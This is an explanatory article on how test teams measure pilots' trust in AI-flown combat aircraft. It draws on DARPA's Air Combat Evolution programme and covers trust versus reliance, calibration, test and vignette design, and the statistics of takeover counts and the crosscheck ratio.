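# Measuring pilots' trust in AI-flown combat aircraft by takeovers and the crosscheck ratio

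## Trust, reliance and the pilot's role in an AI-flown combat aircraft

Military test teams measure pilots' trust in AI-flown combat aircraft to learn whether a pilot will leave software in control of a fighter during close combat, and whether the pilot is right to do so. The software, or autonomy, flies and fights the aircraft without moment-to-moment human control, while the pilot stays aboard and does other work, such as directing nearby uncrewed aircraft. Much of the public research comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in 2019.

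Two behaviours serve as evidence of trust. Testers count how often pilots take back the controls, which they call a takeover or a disengagement. Pilots also look up from their other work to check on the fight, and the crosscheck ratio measures how much they look at what the autonomy is doing relative to that other work. A pilot's result on one measure does not determine the result on the other.

### The dogfight and the division of labour

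A dogfight is a battle between fighter aircraft within sight of each other, in which each side manoeuvres hard to bring its weapons to bear first. The advantage can shift quickly. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple trick in which an aircraft with an opponent closing from behind slows down sharply so that the opponent overshoots. A pilot flying by hand does all this with the stick and throttle, which have enough buttons and switches that the pilot never needs to let go of them.

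DARPA expects dogfights to be rare in future, but its *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) explains why it chose them anyway. New fighter pilots learn to dogfight early because the exercise refines both their skill and the trust others place in them. For software, a dogfight is also a fairly well-defined problem, with a clear objective, a measurable outcome and physical limits on what either aircraft can do. The Next Web's *DARPA to test AI-controlled jets in live-fly dogfights after successful simulations* (2021) reported critics' objections that simulators supply perfect information, which real combat does not, and that only one dogfight in the previous twenty years had involved a US aircraft. These objections cast doubt on the military value of a dogfighting algorithm, but less on the use of dogfights in research on trust, which needs a task that is fast, risky and easy to score.

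In DARPA's programme summary, *ACE*, the human may keep the overall strategy of the engagement and the choice of targets and weapon, while the autonomy handles the details of manoeuvre and tactics. The pilot becomes a "mission commander", though Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who took a doctorate at the University of Iowa, prefers "fighter manager". In remarks that appeared in Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*, Highland said that such a pilot is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm".

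*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a pilot who can take over at any time but is also busy with other tasks, and this combination causes most of the difficulty in measuring trust. One way to take over is to press the paddle switch on the control stick, which pilots call paddling off; in some tests the pilot calls "paddle" instead. Test aircraft also carry a second pilot, the safety pilot, who can fly the aircraft if something goes wrong. In some early trust flights, according to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights*, the safety pilot made the control inputs that the AI had chosen, so that for the evaluation pilot, whose trust the team was measuring, it was as if the AI were flying.

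### Air Combat Evolution

ACE attracted attention for its algorithms, but its managers described it mainly as a programme about trust. When DARPA (2020) announced the contracts for dogfighting software, Tim Grayson, who directed the office in charge, said that the programme was ultimately about "developing a protocol for teaching humans to trust autonomy". The work had four technical areas:

- **Algorithms.** Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and physicsAI wrote software for dogfights by single aircraft and small teams.
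- **Trust.** SoarTech developed ways to model and measure pilots' trust, along with cockpit displays meant to adjust it.
- **Scale.** Dynetics and Lockheed Martin studied how well the algorithms would carry over to larger battles.
- **Aircraft.** Calspan was to supply full-scale L-39 jet trainers for the last phase.

DARPA planned to move from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to full-scale jets, but it later skipped the small aircraft. The software went straight into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in December 2022, saving a year or more (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). In 2023 it flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16 for the first time (DARPA, *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace*, 2024). The programme's best-known result came in August 2020, when Heron Systems' software beat an experienced F-16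 pilot 5-0 in the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that Heron's software had unrealistically perfect information about the fight.

None of this shows whether a pilot in the aircraft would leave the software in control. The trust area addressed that question. SoarTech set out to estimate pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and from physiological data, compare the estimate with the autonomy's actual capabilities, and adjust the pilot's trust accordingly. Its partners included the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, where Air Force test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jets with sensors in the cockpit.

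### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish what people feel about a machine from what they do with it, two things that ordinary speech treats as one. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable, and later researchers have widely adopted this definition. The agent can be a machine or another person. Reliance is a behaviour, in this case whether the pilot leaves the autonomy in control. Lee and See acknowledge that treating reliance as all or nothing is a simplification, since real automation often has many modes and people rely on it by degrees.

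Uncertainty and vulnerability are important parts of the definition. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) argues that if the outcome is certain, or if nothing depends on it, certainty and control take the place of trust. A pilot watching a recorded dogfight may have opinions about the autonomy but has nothing to entrust to it.

Lee and See borrow from social psychology the idea that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances permit. A pilot who has seen the autonomy win several engagements comes to believe that it fights well. That belief supports trust, and trust supports an intention not to take over. Whether the pilot acts on that intention also depends on factors such as workload, grasp of the situation and confidence in flying by hand. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation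 and intend to use it but run out of time to switch it on.

Suppose two pilots are in identical dogfights. The first dislikes how low the autonomy is flying, but is halfway through assigning targets to several drones and decides it would be worse to stop. This pilot leaves the autonomy in control, relying on it without trusting it. The second pilot trusts the autonomy, but takes over because the aircraft is approaching an altitude below which the test rules require a human to fly. If trust were measured by takeovers, the first pilot would appear to trust the autonomy more.

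It is not yet clear how often people's use of automation fails to match their trust in it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators manage four computer tasks at once, with optional automation for each. Neither the aviators' general propensity to trust automation nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how long they left it on. The type of task affected how often they handed work over unprompted, and a heavier workload made them more likely to accept a prompt to do so. They used automation that was 70% reliable about as much as automation that was 90% reliable. With only 17 participants, a modest link between trust and use could easily have gone undetected. The trials were also five-minute sessions at a desk, where mistakes endangered nobody.

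The survey of earlier experiments in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) found that reported trust and trusting behaviour agreed closely in some and diverged considerably in others. In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) conclude that the two generally rise together, and that the link is stronger when combat autonomy is complex and the situation is new. If they are right, a dogfight is a better place to infer trust from behaviour than a desktop task, though the behaviour would still be only indirect evidence of trust.

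### Calibrated trust

More trust is better only if the autonomy performs well enough to justify it. Trustworthiness is how well the autonomy performs in a given situation. Taylor's definition also includes how well people think it performs, but a pilot's trust can only be judged against actual performance. Trust is calibrated when it matches that performance. Overtrust exceeds what the autonomy can do, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it.

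Both errors have occurred outside combat. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Researchers call the first error misuse and the second disuse. In a fighter, misuse could mean leaving the autonomy in control during a fight it is about to lose, while disuse would mean the pilot flies by hand and neglects the larger battle.

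In its summaries, DARPA describes ACE's purpose as both increasing and calibrating trust, but these aims can conflict. Taylor, who worked on the problem at SoarTech, observed that calibration sometimes requires telling the user to trust the system less. Treating every fall in takeovers as progress would reward overtrust, so judging whether a pilot's trust is warranted also requires a separate estimate of how well the autonomy performs.

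It is also not enough for trust to match the autonomy's capability on average. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an autonomy wins nine fights in ten when it starts behind its opponent but four in ten when it starts in front, a pilot who is about equally confident in both cases has poor resolution, even if that confidence is right for the average fight. "Specificity" concerns which part of the system the pilot trusts. With high functional specificity, a pilot might trust the autonomy's gun aiming but doubt its judgement near the ground.

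A single trust score also mixes together trust from several sources. Hoff and Bashir (2015), as summarised by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, distinguish dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust comes from the pilot's personality and existing beliefs, so it is present before the first flight. Situational trust varies with conditions such as the weather and the pilot's mental load or mood, and it can shift quickly for reasons unrelated to the autonomy. Learned trust grows or shrinks with experience of the particular system, and failures on easy tasks damage it more than failures on hard ones. A pilot who takes over less often on the third sortie than on the first may therefore have learned something about the autonomy, or may just have flown in easier conditions.

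### Self-report, behaviour and body signals

Nobody can observe trust directly. Kohn and colleagues sort the available measures into three families:

- **Self-report** consists of questionnaires and rating scales.
- **Behavioural measures** record what people do with the automation, such as using it, overriding it or accepting its advice.
- **Physiological measures** record signals from the body, such as heart rate, the skin's electrical conductance and brain activity.

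Questionnaires are the most direct measure because pilots report their trust itself, but they are poorly suited to a dogfight. One standard form, which Ranes and colleagues gave their aviators after every trial, has 12 items, each rated on a seven-point scale. No pilot can fill that in while supervising a turning fight. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, consider self-report too intrusive for applied settings in general. Waiting until after landing avoids the interruption but reduces the whole fight to one rating, even though trust may have collapsed and recovered several times. By then the pilot also knows who won, which may distort their memory of how much they trusted the AI. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists recall bias among the weaknesses of questionnaires of every sort.

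Body signals can be recorded continuously without asking the pilot anything, but they are hard to interpret. Ranes and colleagues left them out of their analysis of trust because the usable ones track arousal, which they consider closer to stress. A dogfight is stressful whether or not the pilot trusts the software.

Behaviour is practical to record, but as the two imaginary pilots illustrate, someone who thinks highly of the system and someone who does not can both decide to rely on it. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) raises this problem against treating reliance as trust. It is a good reason to record more than one kind of behaviour and to keep asking pilots what they thought.

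A takeover is a form of behaviour. Gaze is harder to classify because Taylor lists eye tracking among the physiological sensors but counts attention to other tasks as behaviour. The crosscheck ratio fits better under behaviour, since it concerns where pilots choose to look, even though recording this requires an eye tracker. Dan Javorsek, the Air Force colonel who managed ACE in its early years, described the idea in remarks that The Next Web quoted. He compared how much pilots check on the autonomy by looking out of the window with how much time they spend on battle management.

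Researchers treat the crosscheck ratio and takeovers as separate measures. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) proposes hours per disengagement as a metric for autonomous aircraft, and separately presents helmet-mounted eye tracking as a way to study divided attention. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) lists disengagement of the autonomy, the crosscheck ratio and mental workload as separate indicators. The crosscheck ratio is therefore not a rate of overrides. A pilot could watch the adversary for an entire engagement, neglect every drone under their command and never touch the stick. That engagement would have no takeovers, even though the gaze record would suggest that the pilot was afraid to look away.

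## Designing a test in which trust can be observed

A takeover or a glance at the adversary indicates something about trust only if the pilot had a real alternative. Pilots who are not allowed to take the controls cannot show distrust by doing so, and those with no other work have no reason to look away from the fight, even if they trust the AI.

The simulator sessions that ACE researchers ran at the University of Iowa show how a test can give a pilot reasons both to watch the autonomy and to look away from it. Sue Halpern described them in *The Rise of A.I. Fighter Pilots* (The New Yorker, 2022). The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker. While the autonomy flew a dogfight, the pilot had an eight-against-eight battle game to play, which was a reason to look away. The researchers set up some skirmishes to favour the pilot's aircraft and others to endanger it, so the pilot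 also had a reason to look back. The pilot was free to paddle off, which disengages the autonomy.

### Simulator or live jet

In a simulator, researchers can start every pilot from the same position, let the autonomy lose, and test software that isn't yet approved for real aircraft. They can also run far more engagements than they could in flight. In 2022, Javorsek compared air combat with self-driving cars and said the car industry had thousands of vehicles, while air combat had one test aircraft. ACE planned to add two more.

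Pilots in a simulator are in no physical danger, so if the autonomy dives towards the ground, they can wait to see what happens. The takeover count is then too low, and the pilots appear to trust software that they might have switched off at the same height in a real jet.

Live flight also adds g-forces, the increase in apparent weight during a hard turn. At 4 g, a two-kilogram helmet weighs on the neck like eight kilograms. Looking over one's shoulder at the adversary takes effort, and an unexpected turn can hurt a pilot who is looking down at a screen. SoarTech's virtual-reality cockpit included a warning of coming manoeuvres, which was not fully working when pilots evaluated it. Taylor expected the warning to be more useful in real flight, where pilots feel these forces. A pilot in a jet can also feel the aircraft tighten its turn, while a pilot in a fixed simulator has to look. A crosscheck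 ratio from a simulator is therefore a poor baseline for one from an aircraft, since the two could differ even if the pilot's trust were the same.

A test flight is less artificial than a simulator, but its danger is also limited, because the evaluation pilot knows that a safety pilot is aboard and will probably step in before a crash. The safety pilot makes the flight safe enough to conduct, but an evaluation pilot who sits calmly through an alarming manoeuvre may be trusting the safety pilot rather than the AI.

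ACE used both simulators and live flight. The Air Force Test Pilot School hosted a trust event in simulators in late January 2023, and DARPA (2023) planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A later that year. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner* that two of Iowa's L-29s spent thirty days at Edwards Air Force Base in California in 2024, supporting a research project on trust in autonomy called Have Fortitude. Starting in the simulator makes sense even for a team mainly interested in live flight, because finding out there that a mission task is too easy wastes an afternoon, while finding out in the air uses up a good part of the flying budget.

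### Real software or a hidden human

The obvious way to measure trust in an autonomous system is to let it fly. This is easy in a simulator but was for a long time nearly impossible in a crewed jet. According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine learning had historically been off limits in flight because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. Before the ACE software went into the X-62A, researchers who wanted real g-forces needed a substitute for the autonomous system.

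Iowa's L-29 flights used a version of the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden human plays the part of a machine and the participant responds to it as a machine. According to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, the safety pilot who carried out the AI's control inputs sat in the front cockpit, with the evaluation pilot behind. Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) also used live combat manoeuvres in which control by autonomous agents was only simulated.

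This arrangement involves less pretence than the classic version, in which the hidden human also makes the decisions. In the L-29, software generated the tactics and a safety pilot carried them out. But having a human fly the aircraft changes what the evaluation pilot feels. Taylor noted that dogfighting autonomy reassesses its situation constantly, often several times a second. A safety pilot cannot reproduce every correction and would probably smooth some of them out. If the real software's jerkiness is one of the things that makes pilots uneasy, the L-29 would make the software seem more trustworthy than it is.

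If the hidden human also chooses the manoeuvres, the researchers can control when things go wrong. They can script a late turn or a descent that looks too steep, while the safety pilot knows exactly how far the manoeuvre will go. Real software may recover from a bad start and spoil a vignette meant to go badly. The drawback is that the test is less repeatable, because no human flies a mistake the same way for every participant.

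The test depends on the evaluation pilot believing that the AI is flying. A pilot who realizes that a colleague in the front seat is flying is trusting or distrusting that colleague, who shares the risk. Such a pilot would presumably relax, look outside less and leave the controls alone. The data would then show high trust in an AI that the pilot did not think was flying. Neither Aerospace Testing International nor The War Zone reported what the Iowa pilots were told before take-off, or whether anyone asked them afterwards who they thought had been flying. Without that information, it is hard to judge how strongly the L-29 results support conclusions about trust in software.

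Deception causes problems beyond its effects on the data. Participants cannot fully consent when researchers withhold the central fact of the test, so the researchers owe them an explanation afterwards. Test pilots belong to a small community, and once a few of them know about the deception, the next group may arrive suspicious. Deception also creates a safety problem, because two people in one aircraft must always agree about which of them is flying, and the test deliberately misleads one of them about this. The takeover procedure has to work anyway. For example, the evaluation pilot can call "paddle", and the safety pilot can acknowledge the call and hand over control.

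There is less reason to use deception now that real software can fly the X-62A. Safety pilots aboard that aircraft can disengage the AI independently, although Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the aircraft's dogfights. A trust test should record any disengagement by a safety pilot separately from the evaluation pilot's takeovers. Otherwise, a cautious safety pilot could end every alarming fight before the evaluation pilot decided whether to take over, and the absence of takeovers could be mistaken for trust.

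### Work that competes for attention

The mission task competes with the autonomy for the pilot's attention. If the task is too easy, the pilot finishes it and watches the fight because there is nothing else to do, which raises the crosscheck ratio even if the pilot trusts the autonomy. If the task is too hard, the pilot stops checking because there is no time, which looks like trust. The task's difficulty should fall between these extremes, and probably needs adjusting for pilots of different skill.

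The task must also matter to the pilot. An arithmetic puzzle is easy to score, but a fighter pilot who thinks the aircraft is about to lose a dogfight will sensibly abandon the puzzle. The Iowa battle game was closer to the job pilots would have in a real mission. Smith and Schnell likewise gave participants non-flying tasks directly related to the combat scenario. Researchers can score such tasks, and neglecting them has consequences for the pilot.

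However, realism can make the gaze data misleading. If the mission display shows all the aircraft in the area, including the pilot's own and the one it is fighting, the pilot can follow the dogfight without looking up. The eye tracker then counts those glances as attention to the mission task, even though the pilot is checking on the autonomy. Designers can avoid this by leaving the dogfight off the mission display, which makes the test somewhat less realistic, or by treating that part of the display as a separate gaze region.

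A mission task may also include a second autonomous system. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), Dynetics and SoarTech developed an interface in ACE's first phase that let pilots do the mission commander's work, but the research concerned the pilots' trust in the dogfighting software. If the drones in the larger battle behave erratically, the pilot will spend more time on them and less on the dogfight. The crosscheck ratio then falls because the pilot distrusts the drones. The simulated drones should therefore be reliable and need little attention, unless the researchers want to study trust in them.

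In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied trust in drones by putting 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator to attack air defences with the help of four drones. The drones pooled their sensor data and gave a confidence score for whether each of five suspected targets was real or a decoy. To increase the workload, the experimenters turned some nearby fishing boats hostile, so that participants had to steer around them. Each participant flew four missions, and the order varied between participants so that practice would not favour one mission over another.

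In their published schedule, however, workload varies together with the accuracy of the drones' advice. The drones' scores were accurate for 7 of the 10 suspected targets in the two busy missions, which had hostile boats, but for only 2 of the 10 in the two quiet missions, which had none. Comparing busy missions with quiet ones therefore also means comparing mostly good advice with mostly bad advice, and varying the order of the missions does not fix this. A dogfight test would have the same problem if the autonomy flew worse whenever the mission task was light, because a pilot's frequent checking could then come from spare time or from justified doubt.

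### Vignettes that go well and vignettes that go badly

In a test where the autonomy wins every fight, a pilot who trusts it blindly and a pilot who trusts it for good reason will behave the same way, and neither will take over. If every vignette is disastrous, pilots soon learn to take over at once, and the test cannot show whether they would have left a competent autonomy alone. The Iowa sessions mixed skirmishes that favoured the pilot with others that endangered the pilot, so the measures of trust could at least rise or fall.

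An autonomy that starts with an opponent close behind it is in trouble even if it flies perfectly. A pilot who takes over in that position may think the software is flying badly, or may want control because the situation looks desperate. To separate these explanations, a test needs four kinds of vignette, combining sound or faulty flying with a good or bad starting position. Pilots are responding to the autonomy if takeovers rise with faulty flying from either position, but to the danger if takeovers rise only with bad starts.

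The starting position also affects the pilot's workload before the autonomy has done anything. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, examined how the distance between the two aircraft, their relative position and the pilot's other tasks affect mental workload during a fight. A pilot can glance at an opponent directly ahead but has to twist round to see one behind the wing. Comparisons between pilots are most reliable when they have all flown the same set of vignettes, as the nine pilots in Highland and colleagues' live-flight study did.

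Test designers have to weigh realism against the number of observations when they decide how often the autonomy should fail. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* described a simulator experiment in which fighter pilots monitored four drones in each of six scenarios. Four of the scenarios included an unreliable drone. Assuming there was only one in each of those four, every pilot saw 20 reliable drones and 4 unreliable ones. Failure was therefore the exception, as it would have to be in any system that an air force had accepted for service. But rare failures yield few observations, so a test with only a handful of flights may have to include more failures than a real squadron would ever see.

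The order of the vignettes also matters, because trust carries over from one to the next. A pilot whose first vignette ends in a simulated death will watch the second one closely even if it goes well. Researchers can vary the order between pilots and avoid patterns that a pilot could learn, such as a bad fight after every two good ones.

### What the pilot is told

Instructions can produce the behaviour that researchers later interpret as trust. If the briefing tells pilots to monitor the autonomy closely, a high crosscheck ratio shows that they followed the instruction. If it tells them that takeovers will spoil the data, few will take over. This is why the Iowa pilots' freedom to paddle off matters, and pilots must believe they have it. A neutral briefing would tell them that they may take over whenever they judge it right and that both the fight and the larger battle count towards the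 result.

Researchers must also decide whether to tell pilots how good the autonomy is. Stating a win rate gives every pilot the same starting point, but their first behaviour may then reflect trust in the briefer. If pilots are told nothing, they develop trust from experience, but this takes more flights and their initial trust depends on whatever they have read in the news. Either approach is defensible as long as every pilot hears the same thing.

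Pilots continue to receive information after take-off. SoarTech's headset display included an estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Taylor warned that an interface could lower trust even when the autonomy performs well. Scielzo and Lin told participants whether they had correctly destroyed or classified a target, so they could learn during the mission how good the drones' advice was. A pilot who never finds out which fights the autonomy would have won can learn much less about how good it is. Displays and feedback should be identical across vignettes unless the test is about them.

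### What to record

At a minimum, the test should record who has control at each moment and where the pilot is looking. These data are hard to interpret without a record of the fight, because a glance outside could be routine or could follow a sudden dive. The test should also record both aircraft's positions and speeds, the score on the mission task and the pilot's radio calls, with everything timed by the same clock. A takeover two seconds after the autonomy lost track of its opponent suggests something different from one two seconds before. Smith and Schnell recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust together, which allows this sort of comparison.

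The equipment may limit the design. A headset can surround the pilot with a simulated sky and track the eyes, but it hides the real cockpit. Scielzo and Lin had a headset but used a display outside the window instead, because participants needed to use a real tablet. They also lost much of the data from their wrist sensors, which they blamed on the simulator's metal shell, and could use only the optical pulse signal. A short trial in the actual cockpit, with every sensor running, would catch such a failure before the participants arrive.

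Pilots can be asked about their trust during the flight. Scielzo and Lin put a five-point trust scale on the tablet, and the scale blinked if the participant had not answered for 45 seconds. This gives a running record, which a questionnaire after landing cannot. In a dogfight, however, a blinking scale would draw the pilot's eyes away from both the adversary and the mission task, which would alter the gaze record. Interviews after the flight avoid this problem.

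### When the manipulation fails

Most of these designs assume that pilots will trust the autonomy less if researchers make it worse. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested that assumption with 22 US Army drone operators and could not confirm it. Each operator spent an hour in a simulator searching a busy civilian area for a high-value target. They also had to confirm or deny alerts about enemy armoured vehicles from a new target identification system. The system was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% accurate for the rest, and the scenario was otherwise the same.

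After the mission, the operators filled in two established trust questionnaires, and neither showed a difference between the groups. Wilson and colleagues had expected a large effect, one standard deviation, but found less than a fifth of that. They concluded that the manipulation did not work without modification.

The result is weaker evidence than it first appears. The team had planned for 34 operators, but pandemic restrictions left only 11 in each group. With groups that small, a standard two-sided test has only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect as large as the team expected. The result is therefore compatible with either no effect or a fairly substantial one.

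Answers to two individual questions did differ between the groups. Operators with the 90% system agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, and that when uncertain they believed the system over themselves. Wilson and colleagues treated the question on consistency as a check that operators had noticed the difference in accuracy. But both questions appear to come from the longer of the two trust questionnaires, and testing a couple of dozen items separately should produce about one difference by chance. The team also found a larger gap in trust among the most tired operators, who had come to the laboratory after more than 12 hours on duty. That analysis divides 22 people into six groups, an average of fewer than four per group, so the result is better treated as an idea to test in another experiment.

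Several things may explain why the operators' trust hardly changed. The earlier experiments on which Wilson and colleagues modelled theirs used a wider range of reliability levels, such as 100%, 80% and 60%. The difference between 90% and 70% means two extra false alarms in every ten alerts, which may be hard to notice while searching for someone in a crowd. The same difference had little effect on how the aviators in Ranes and colleagues' study behaved. The briefing may also have mattered. Operators were told to verify every alert, so a false alarm took up some of their time but never led them into a serious mistake.

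The same thing could easily happen in a dogfight. Suppose researchers make the autonomy fly worse in half the vignettes and the crosscheck ratio does not change. The ratio may be a poor measure of trust, the pilots may not have noticed the worse flying, or they may have noticed it and not thought it mattered. Only the first explanation counts against the ratio, and researchers cannot tell from the gaze data alone which one is right.

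So researchers need to check that the manipulation worked. The flight record can show whether the autonomy flew worse in the vignettes where they intended it to. Pilots can then rate how well it flew, separately from how much they trusted it. It is best to start with a small trial in which the gap in performance is obvious, and to narrow the gap later. When a hidden human is flying, researchers should also ask pilots who they thought was in control, but only after the last flight, because asking earlier would suggest that a human might be flying.

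## Counting takeovers and stick interventions

A test team first has to decide which events count as takeovers, because control of a fighter can pass from software to a human in several ways, and the evaluation pilot chooses only some of them.

### What counts as a takeover

Paddling off is the clearest case: the pilot presses a switch, the autonomy disengages and the flight computer records the time. Other cases need a rule, which the team should write before the first flight so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. One workable scheme looks like this:

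| Event | What happens | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Paddling off | The pilot presses the paddle switch | Takeover |
| Overpowering the stick | The pilot pushes or pulls hard enough to override the autonomy | Takeover, even if the autonomy resumes when the pilot lets go |
| Nudge | The pilot adds a small, brief input while the autonomy keeps flying | Partial intervention, in a separate column |
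| Verbal stop | The pilot calls "paddle" | Takeover, timed from the start of the call |
| Safety pilot steps in | The safety pilot takes control unprompted | Early end to the engagement |
| Automatic cut-out | The aircraft disengages the autonomy after a fault or at a preset limit | Early end to the engagement |

When an engagement ends early, the team should keep only the data up to that point, since nobody knows what the evaluation pilot would have done next.

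Nudges are the hardest to classify. A pilot who eases the nose up a few degrees and lets go has corrected the autonomy without taking over, which fits Lee and See's point that people rely on automation by degrees. Counting a nudge as a full takeover overstates the pilot's distrust, but ignoring it loses a mild sign of doubt. The simplest solution is to report the takeover rate both with and without nudges. Small inputs can also be accidental. An F-16's stick hardly moves and responds to force, so a hand resting on it in a hard turn may register as an input. A short trial in which pilots hold the stick while the autonomy flies would show how much force to ignore.

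Pilots can also prepare to take over without doing so. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests of a small two-seat aeroplane, which the Canadian company Ribbit had fitted with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. The test pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch during take-off and moved away once the aircraft was safely established in flight. The software was in control both times, so a count of takeovers would not distinguish them. A cockpit camera, or a touch sensor on the paddle switch, could record how long pilots keep a hand ready.

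The team should log the time, size, duration and cause of each event. The time is when the pilot first acted, and the team should also note when the situation that prompted the action began, to measure how quickly the pilot responded. Size can be the peak force on the stick, or how far the aircraft departed from the path the autonomy had commanded. Duration runs until the autonomy has control again, and it distinguishes a two-second correction from a decision to fly the rest of the fight by hand. Two presses of the paddle a second apart are probably one decision, so the team needs a rule for merging them, such as counting events less than five seconds apart as one.

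Instruments can supply every entry for a takeover except its cause, which the team has to infer from the flight record and the pilot's explanation, using a fixed codebook. Ranes and colleagues define an intervention as taking manual control even when the automation is accurate, so a high count may include many needless takeovers as well as correct ones.

### Choosing what to divide by

The disengagement rate is the number of takeovers divided by exposure, meaning the opportunity to take over. Testers can measure exposure in hours, engagements or risky moments, and the choice can reverse a comparison between two pilots. In this invented example, both pilots take over four times, always at a risky moment and never twice in one engagement:

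| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with the autonomy in control | 5 | 2 |
| Engagements | 20 | 20 |
| Risky moments | 8 | 16 |
| Takeovers per hour | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Takeovers per engagement | 20% | 20% |
| Takeovers per risky moment | 50% | 25% |

The first pilot's five hours include long, quiet stretches between fights, while the second pilot spends almost all of the time fighting. The second pilot appears to trust the autonomy much less than the first when takeovers are counted per hour, but more when they are counted per risky moment. The two appear to trust it equally when takeovers are counted per engagement.

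Hours are easy to record and suit a squadron that wants to follow one aircraft type over months. Engagements suit a test built from vignettes, provided every pilot flies the same ones. Counting by risky moments comes closest to measuring trust as Lee and See define it, which requires that the person has something to lose. It is also the most open to abuse, because an analyst who decides what was risky after seeing the takeovers will tend to find risk wherever a pilot took over. The team therefore has to define risky moments from the flight record alone, for instance as any time when the adversary is behind the aircraft and within gun range.

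Exposure should include only the time when the autonomy was flying. If a pilot hand-flies one hour of a six-hour flight, the exposure is five hours. A takeover also removes later chances to take over. A pilot who disengages the autonomy twenty seconds into every fight never reaches the dangerous part with it in control, and so has few risky moments in which to take over.

Survival analysis models the time until the first takeover, and can also use engagements that ended without one. However, its standard form assumes that whatever cut an engagement short was unrelated to how likely the evaluation pilot was to take over. A safety pilot who steps in at the most frightening moments violates that assumption, because those are the moments when the evaluation pilot was about to take over.

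### What a small count can show

Flight tests are expensive, so takeover counts are usually small. Suppose a pilot takes over four times in five hours, a rate of 0.8 per hour. The usual model for such counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that takeovers are independent and occur at a steady average rate. The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which four or more takeovers would occur in five hours only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would. This gives 1.09 to 10.24 takeovers in five hours, or about 0.2 to 2.0 per hour, so the pilot's true rate could be as low as about a quarter of the observed rate or more than twice as high.

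Comparisons between counts are even less reliable. If engineers updated the software and the same pilot took over only once in the next five hours, the drop from four takeovers to one would be weak evidence that trust had grown. If nothing had changed, each of the five takeovers would have been equally likely to occur in either period, and a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time.

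A count of zero also leaves the true takeover rate uncertain. If a pilot takes over with probability *p* in each engagement, the chance of seeing no takeovers in 30 engagements is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so seeing none in 30 is still compatible with a true rate of almost one in ten. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which here gives 10%. The X-62A's record of dogfights without use of the safety switch cannot be converted into a rate unless the number of dogfights is also known.

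These calculations treat every engagement as independent, although several come from the same pilot. Suppose nine pilots each fly nine vignettes and none takes over. If the 81 engagements were independent, the upper limit on the takeover rate would be 3.6%. But some pilots may almost never take over while others do so often, in which case the effective sample size is nine pilots. Even if 28% of all pilots took over often, a group of nine would have a 5% chance of including none of them. Statistical models that give each pilot their own rate can allow for such differences, but they need more than a handful of pilots to estimate them well.

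*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock, gives (1.96/δ)² as the number of events needed to estimate a rate to within a fraction δ with 95% confidence. Estimating a takeover rate to within 20% therefore requires about 96 takeovers. For a pilot who takes over 0.8 times an hour, that means 120 hours of autonomous flight. Few test programmes could give one pilot that many hours, so most can estimate a rate only for a group.

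### From miles per disengagement to hours per disengagement

The takeover count has a precedent in self-driving cars, whose developers used miles per disengagement to track progress. A higher figure means fewer takeovers per mile. In his 2022 briefing, Javorsek argued that military aviation should adopt the equivalent, hours per disengagement. The pilot with four takeovers in five hours averaged 1.25 hours per disengagement, with an interval of about 0.5 to 4.6 hours.

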